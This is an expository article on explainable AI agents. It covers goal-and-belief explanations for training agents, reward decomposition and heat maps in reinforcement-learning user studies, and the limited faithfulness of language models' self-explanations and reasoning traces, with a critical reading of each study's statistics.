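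When the agent has several ways to achieve a parent goal, the goal is a poor explanation for its choice because it applies to all of them. "To extinguish the fire" would explain using water as well as using foam, whereas the belief "There is no water" explains why the agent chose foam. This is probably why the novices nearly always preferred a belief in such cases.

Overall, the instructors preferred goals and the novices preferred beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices learn more from beliefs, which are harder to guess from the situation, or that experts think more about the bigger picture. But the difference comes partly from which actions each group judged. Seven of the 16 actions the novices judged were alternatives or steps needed only in some situations, and the instructors judged no actions of these types. For steps in a fixed order, the two groups' preferences were fairly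 similar.

In the third study, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions from 1 to 5. Each person rated only one kind of explanation. Parent goals scored between 2.9 and 3.2 for usefulness, depending on the type of action, and beliefs between 2.4 and 2.8. The best score for any kind was 3.4. This is only slightly above neutral, because the middle of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3, not the 2.5 that Harbers and colleagues use as the average.

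Participants had rated answers with just one goal or belief. When they could choose from the cook's goal tree, they often picked one of each. Harbers and colleagues therefore recommend giving both the nearest belief and the parent goal, such as "There is a victim, and I want to save him." They make an exception when the parent goal adds nothing, as in "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop", where the goal above that, buying ingredients, is more informative.

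None of these studies tested whether trainees understood a scenario better after hearing the explanations. The researchers left that for later work. In a later study of negotiation training, participants said that an agent's explanations helped them understand its motives, though this was their own judgment rather than a test result.

### Why this and not that?

A trainee who asks "Why did you use foam?" often means "Why foam and not water?" *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a method for answering such contrastive questions. These questions differ from the counterfactuals a refused loan applicant might receive, because they are about something the agent actually did.

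The method also uses a goal tree, and it adds preferences to the goals and beliefs. Winikoff's example is an agent that can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The agent fetches its own card. Asked why, it would give six reasons:

- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
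- Ann, the colleague with the coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.

When someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, most of these reasons are irrelevant. Both cards serve the goal of getting kitchen coffee, so the method removes that goal and everything that only explains why the agent chose the kitchen. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

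Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 random trees and found that contrastive questions made explanations significantly shorter. An experiment with people gave some evidence that they preferred contrastive answers, and that these answers increased trust and the feeling of understanding. But explanations had no clear benefit over none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. This is a problem for goal-driven explanation in general, because the answers already used the everyday terms that people are supposed to find natural.

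### People supply their own reasons

The case for these terms comes from psychology. People understand each other through a theory of mind, attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others and using them to predict what others will do. Anjomshoae and colleagues cite evidence that people do the same with robots. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, as distinct from the mechanical stance, which explains an object by physical causes, and the design stance, which explains it by its function. For example, someone might say that a delivery robot stopped because its motor lost power (mechanical), because its sensor is built to stop it near obstacles (design), or because it wants to let someone pass (intentional).

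*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that people expect agents to explain themselves much as humans do. An explanation in terms of goals and beliefs can replace the reason users would otherwise make up, without requiring them to learn new concepts.

A goal-based explanation, like any other, can be plausible without being faithful. Someone told that a robot "wants to let people pass" may also expect it to wait for a child behind a parked car, although it may not be programmed to do so.

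A robot can also apply theory of mind to its user by modeling what the user believes. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites studies in which people found such robots more helpful and more trustworthy. But the paper reports that robots' explanations may fail to improve understanding or decisions, and that none of the studies it discusses used criteria designed for evaluating explanations.

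### From generation to reception

Anjomshoae and colleagues divide explanation into three phases. In the generation phase, the agent works out why it acted, which for the firefighter means finding the goals and beliefs above an action. In the communication phase, it decides what to tell the user and in what form, for example leaving out the fire that the trainee can already see. The reception phase concerns how well the user understands the explanation.

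Communication becomes harder when one person supervises many agents. In the drone project, one operator is responsible for several drones, which all report their decisions and any unexpected events. An assistant program can filter these reports and pass on only the most important ones, though the operator can still ask for the rest. The researchers planned to compare filtered explanations with full explanations and with none. They planned to give operators a tedious spreadsheet task at the same time, to see which kind of explanation left more time for it.

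Anjomshoae and colleagues add a loop from reception back to generation, because one explanation is often not enough. The agent would keep a model of what the user knows and update it after each explanation. A trainee who has just learned there is no water would get a different answer to the next question.

### What the reviews found

For their 2019 review, Anjomshoae and colleagues collected 303 papers and kept 62, all published between 2008 and 2018. Robots working with people made up 29% of the applications, robot navigation 20%, games 17%, search and rescue 10% and training 9%.

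The most common reasons for wanting explanations were transparency (28 papers) and trust (22 papers). Only four papers gave education, and only three gave debugging. At least three of the four education papers were by Harbers and her co-workers. A paper could give more than one reason.

User studies appeared in 59% of the papers, another 9% evaluated their explanations with an algorithm, and the remaining 32% had no evaluation. Most of the user studies involved fairly simple scenarios. Of the 62 papers, 39 did not base their explanations on any theory from psychology or social science, although the argument for goal-driven explanation depends on how people think. Few papers adapted explanations to the individual user.

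Explainable agency long remained a small part of explainable AI. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, collected the open challenges named in 58 papers, mostly surveys, and found that only one named explainable agency. This count somewhat understates interest in the subject, since ten of the papers named cooperation between people and machines.

*Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023) found that research on explainable agents and robots had spread from a few areas in 2016, such as navigation and healthcare, to many more by 2020. It distinguishes deliberative agents, which plan with a model of the world, from reactive agents, which respond directly to what they sense, and hybrids of the two. BDI is the most widely used design for deliberative agents.

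In a later review, *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024) found promising progress, but no agreement on what explainability means and no robust way to assess it. They also found that existing systems could not explain the full range of a robot's behaviour, which depends on many sensors, motors and programs at once. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* criticises researchers who call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose.

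Another difficulty is that the agent has more than one goal. According to Montese's *Explaining Agent Intentions* (2026), existing methods often assume that an agent has one goal or several independent ones. The firefighter's goals are not independent, because it has to stop fighting the fire to save the victim.

### The two kinds of explanation compared

Data-driven and goal-driven explanations differ in the following ways.

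| | Data-driven explanation | Goal-driven explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | One output, or the model that produced it | A course of action |
| Typical question | Why did this input lead to this output? | Why did you do that? |
| Main audience | Developers, experts who use the model, people affected by a decision | People who work with the agent, usually without technical training |
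| Vocabulary | Features, training examples, internal features | Goals, beliefs, preferences |
| Main test of success | Faithfulness to the model, and forward simulation | Users' understanding and trust, and how well they work with the agent |

The division between the two kinds of explanation is least clear for the audience, since a refused loan applicant is also a lay user. The tests of success also overlap, because both kinds can be convincing and wrong. A user study would probably not reveal that a firefighting agent's record contains an action it never finished, since the participants see only the answers. To find that error, someone would have to compare the record with what the program did.

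A single machine may need both goal-based and data-driven explanations. The virtual firefighter uses a rule its designers wrote to infer a fire from smoke and the sound of flames. A real robot might instead get such beliefs from a neural network that classifies camera images. If the network mistook a coat for a person, the robot might enter an empty building and explain that there was a victim inside. That explanation would correctly report the belief behind the action, but an engineer would need a data-driven explanation, such as a heat map of the image, to find out why the network made the mistake.

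### Goals that nobody wrote down

The firefighter can report its goals because its designers wrote them into the program. An agent that learns by trial and reward has a policy for selecting actions, but the policy contains no list of goals. Sado and colleagues classify agents trained by one common form of this learning as reactive, with no model of the world. The designers know what they rewarded, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training. A language model can write "I went in to save the victim" about any agent. Like Claude's account of how it adds, though, the sentence may not describe the computation that produced the action.

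Users then have to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour and any explanations researchers can compute. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested this with several agents trained to pursue different goals in the video game Pacman. The 100 participants tried to identify an agent's goal with the help of explanations of its decisions. Their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right.

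## Explaining a game-playing agent to 124 non-experts

When an agent learns by trial and reward, its designers can keep the different kinds of reward separate during training. The trained agent can then display an estimate of how much of each kind an action will bring. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether showing these estimates helps people with no training in AI, and compared this method with heat maps.

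### Splitting the value of an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state (such as the current screen of a game), takes an action, and receives a reward (such as a change in the score). The agent in this study learned a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from it. Later rewards count for less, so with the study's discount factor of 0.9, 100 points count as 90 if they arrive one step later and 81 if two steps later. After training, the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

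A single Q-value doesn't show where the expected points come from. Reward decomposition splits it by type of reward:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the state, *a* is the action and the sum runs over the reward types *c*. A separate neural network learns each type's value. In this invented example, the agent can attack one of two enemy forts.

| Type of reward | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
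|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +40 | +20 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +60 | +100 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −30 | −70 |
| Total | 70 | 50 |

The agent attacks the large fort instead of the small one. It predicts that this choice will earn 40 fewer points for destroying forts but 20 more for damaging them, and lose 40 fewer points to penalties. Users see these numbers as bars in a chart.

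The bars are faithful in the same way as the points in the pneumonia model, because the agent adds them up to choose its action. But each number comes from a neural network, so the bars don't show why the agent expects a penalty of 30. The designers must also define the reward types before the agent starts learning, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, so they can't simply add bars to an agent they have already trained.

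### Fourteen decisions in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank or fort and must attack one of four objects on each map. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its friends. After destroying something, it moves to a new map but keeps the damage it has taken.

The participants were 124 people at Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours. All four groups saw the agent's actions and the score. One group saw no explanations, and the other three saw heat maps, reward bars, or both. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to these groups instead of individual people, so differences between sessions could have affected the results.

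To make the heat maps, the software changed one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whether it was an enemy, and measured how much each reward bar changed. Each bar had five maps, so the fourth group had a lot to look at.

At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored each description, giving 25% for each of four basic concepts, adding a little for finer points and deducting a little for errors.

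| Comparison of description scores | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw heat maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. The other two comparisons support the reward bars more than the heat maps. Anderson and colleagues don't report a test of both explanations against reward bars alone, so it is unclear how much the heat maps added.

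### What people noticed

The descriptions also differed in content.

| What the person noticed | Number of people | Of these, how many saw the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 saw reward bars |
| It considers future points | 13 | 9 saw reward bars |
| It expects penalties that it should not expect | 8 | 8 saw reward bars |
| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 saw heat maps |

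Anderson and colleagues call the third of these "paranoia". The trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another choice, yet its reward bars often showed large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. Its behaviour gave little sign of this, so it makes sense that only participants who saw the bars noticed. If half the participants had seen them, all eight who noticed would have been in that half by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

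The result for heat maps is weaker. If half the participants had seen heat maps, there would be about a 15% chance that at least 10 of the 15 people who noticed the change near death came from that half, even if the maps made no difference. The researchers also picked these four observations out of 18 because they showed interesting differences between the groups.

The false penalties came from training, when the agent explored the game by making some random moves, which sometimes hit friends. Its learning algorithm, SARSA, estimates the value of behaviour that includes such moves. The random moves stopped after training, but the networks still predicted the penalties. The bars therefore showed the agent's estimates correctly, but the estimates were wrong for the finished agent.

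One participant wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen" on a map full of friendly forts. The highest-scoring participant described it as worried about its allies and said it attacked the largest base to take more damage, because living longer would force it to attack friends. Both had seen reward bars, and the second had also seen heat maps. Both explained the agent in terms of fears or goals, which neither display shows. An engineer who wanted to correct the estimates would also need to know about the random moves in training.

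### Why better descriptions did not bring better predictions

Participants' predictions did not improve over the 14 decisions, and the most helpful explanation varied from one decision to the next. On four decisions, at least 75% of the people with no explanation predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. On two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. On one of these two decisions, everyone who had only reward bars predicted incorrectly.

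Reward bars may have helped participants predict a decision where the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friend. Most participants (77%) predicted it wrongly, but about two thirds of those who got it right had seen the bars.

On three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. On one of these, a person without explanations correctly chose the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both tried to combine several heat maps and bars. The group with both also took longer on every decision than expected from adding together the extra time for each explanation. It ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

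The explanations that produced the best descriptions therefore did not reliably help people predict the next action. This may be partly because participants predicted each action before seeing its explanation, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier maps. They also saw only 14 decisions, and more practice might have helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, so that people who don't need one aren't distracted by it.

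### Reading an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) gave people a task better suited to reward bars. They trained several agents with different priorities in a driving game and in Pacman, and asked participants to work out what each agent preferred. After exclusions, 127 participants remained for the driving game and 159 for Pacman.

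Some participants saw reward bars and others saw short videos. The researchers also showed some groups randomly chosen moments and others decisive ones, where the Q-values of the possible actions differed most. Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. Showing decisive moments in the videos helped only in Pacman.

One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a fairly small difference. Participants identified this preference 55% of the time with reward bars for decisive moments, 44% with bars for random moments and 18% with videos of random moments.

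An agent's priorities can't always be identified from the designers' reward rules alone. In Pacman, a normal pill is worth 1 point and a ghost that Pacman can eat is worth 20 to 160. An agent trained on these rewards still concentrated on the pills because the maze contains so many of them. An explanation based only on the points per item would probably have identified the ghosts as the agent's priority. The bars reflect how much of each reward the agent expects to collect, so they can show that it favours the pills.

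Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. Participants had to rank the types of reward, and the bars showed a value for each type, so people could answer partly by reading the chart. People answered better with the bars than with the videos of decisive moments, but they were no more confident or satisfied. As in the studies of classifiers, people's ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation had helped them.

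### Heat maps read as causes

Heat maps did less well in an earlier study that combined them with summaries of an agent's behaviour. Septon and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where the important information is, but not how it affects the agent's choice. For example, a highlighted ghost on a Pacman screen could be one to chase or avoid.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tried to make this clearer by removing whole objects from the screen. An object counts as good for the agent if removing it lowers the Q-value of the chosen action, and as bad if removing it raises the Q-value. The researchers asked 40 people whether a set of these maps matched a video of Pacman they had just watched. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They improved from 56.5% in the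 first half of the test to 65.5% in the second, so practice may help.

Researchers can also misread heat maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that used heat maps as evidence. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had support from a further experiment.

Atrey and colleagues tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the bricks behind it. A heat map can be bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers moved the bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the map should have been just as bright at the tunnel's new position,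 but the brightness changed with the location. The original map may have been accurate for that screen, but it did not support the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

The researchers also studied Amidar, a maze game in which the heat maps often highlighted the displayed score. They changed the score in four ways, for example by fixing it at one number or replacing it with random ones. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the heat maps highlighted the score about as brightly as before. The maps correctly indicated that the score mattered, but they could not show how changing it would affect the agent's play.

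Atrey and colleagues had themselves thought that enemies in Amidar became brighter on the heat map as they came closer to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness. The researchers recommend using heat maps to suggest explanations, then changing the game to test them.

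They also object that blurring or greying out pixels can produce screens that could never occur in a game. This applies less to the strategy game, because Anderson and colleagues mostly changed the properties of objects, such as turning an enemy into a friend. However, Anderson's team told participants that the heat maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is easy to understand, but it encourages people to treat a bright area as the reason for an action.

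### When a language model explains itself

Reward bars and heat maps require people to interpret numbers or pictures. A language model can explain its reasons in ordinary sentences, but these explanations can be unfaithful, as Claude's account of how it adds shows. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations are still useful.

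Their 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of about 700 in each phase. Some of that gain could be due to chance or to seeing the question again.

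An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the second question. It could also mislead people. In one case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. On questions that reversed an assumption, such as "If there were no king of France but a president instead", people were right only 40% of the time even with explanations, which is worse than guessing.

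Hong and Roth view the results more favourably and conclude that self-explanations can help users understand a model. Most of their evidence comes from other language models standing in for participants. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15. But the language model's predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, so these large gains are weak evidence about human users.

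In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers. High school graduates judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

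One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model DeepSeek R1 writes before it answers, and a third saw a summary of this trace. A fourth group saw an argument that the answer was right, written afterwards by a different model, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
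|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. The table supports this only in part. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw a trace accepted more of the correct answers but about as many of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and they state that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. But it was highest without any explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest with arguments for and against, at 40.9%.

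Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so by a rough calculation a difference of up to 14 percentage points between two groups could be due to chance. Arguments for and against may help people reject wrong answers, but it would take a larger study to confirm the gain of about 7 points.

The last column shows a clearer pattern. People most often said they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they read the one-sided argument, which a different model had written. They said so least often when they read the reasoning trace, the only text in the study that the answering model had written while working towards its answer. The trace may not accurately show how that model worked either, but the argument can't be a record of it, because another model wrote it afterwards.

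### Agents that act over many steps

A language model acting as an agent may give a reason for every action, so researchers can compare its reasons with its actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, did this with language models that played poker against one another and against simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each action, each agent wrote down its reasons and the action it had chosen. It also kept a profile of each opponent, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness, and could use these profiles in its next decision.

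The researchers checked the stated reasons against the action and facts about the game, such as the odds of winning. Most reasons passed at the start of a hand, when players have seen only their own cards. After the first shared cards appeared, far more contradicted the action or the facts, or left out something important. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex. But they also counted implausible reasons as unfaithful, so an agent that played badly and reported its bad reasoning accurately could fail their test.

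A second experiment tested whether the agents' stated beliefs affected their actions. The researchers changed one trait in an opponent's profile, left the rest of the situation the same and ran the decision again. The action changed about a quarter of the time, and nearly 90% of those changes were in the expected direction. The profiles therefore influenced the agents' play to some extent.

Other failures develop more slowly. For example, an agent can lose track of the state of the task, which Chaduvula and colleagues found more often in failed runs. An agent handling airline bookings can make a small mistake about a customer's booking that goes unnoticed until a much later action makes it impossible to correct. The agent's stated reasons help find such mistakes, but Chaduvula and colleagues consider them insufficient because they are self-reported. They recommend linking each stated reason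 to the action that followed, its result and the agent's updated record of the task.

Researchers are also adapting feature attribution to these long records. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark for tracing an agent's behaviour back to the parts of its record that caused it, such as user instructions, tool results and memory, which may come many steps before the action. The features are parts of the record instead of pixels or words, but the method still has to show that a highlighted step affected the agent's behaviour.

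### Does the distinction still hold?

The 2019 review that introduced the terms "data-driven" and "goal-driven" explanation linked the first to models and the second to agents that deal with lay users. Learned agents don't fit this division. Anderson and colleagues used heat maps, developed for classifiers, to explain an agent to people without AI training. Reward bars come from inside a neural network but show the agent's expected rewards, so they are both data-driven and goal-driven.

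The distinction still applies to the questions people ask. If an airline agent misreads a date and cancels a customer's flight twenty steps later, "to book you on an earlier flight" may correctly answer the customer's question, but an engineer needs to find the misread date. The same was true of the robot that mistook a coat for a person.

The two kinds of explanation are harder to separate when someone has to check the answer. Unlike the virtual firefighter's, a language model's stated goal may have played no part in its choice of action. Testing whether it did requires data-driven methods, such as changing that goal and observing whether the agent acts differently.

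A language agent's written plan is good evidence of what the agent will do only if tests show that the agent follows it. Many language agents write a plan and reread it before each step, so the plan could work like the firefighter's intentions. The poker experiment partly supports this comparison, because changing a written belief changed some actions. But the firefighter acts only on the beliefs and goals its program uses, while a language model can also respond to anything else in its input or to patterns it learned in training.
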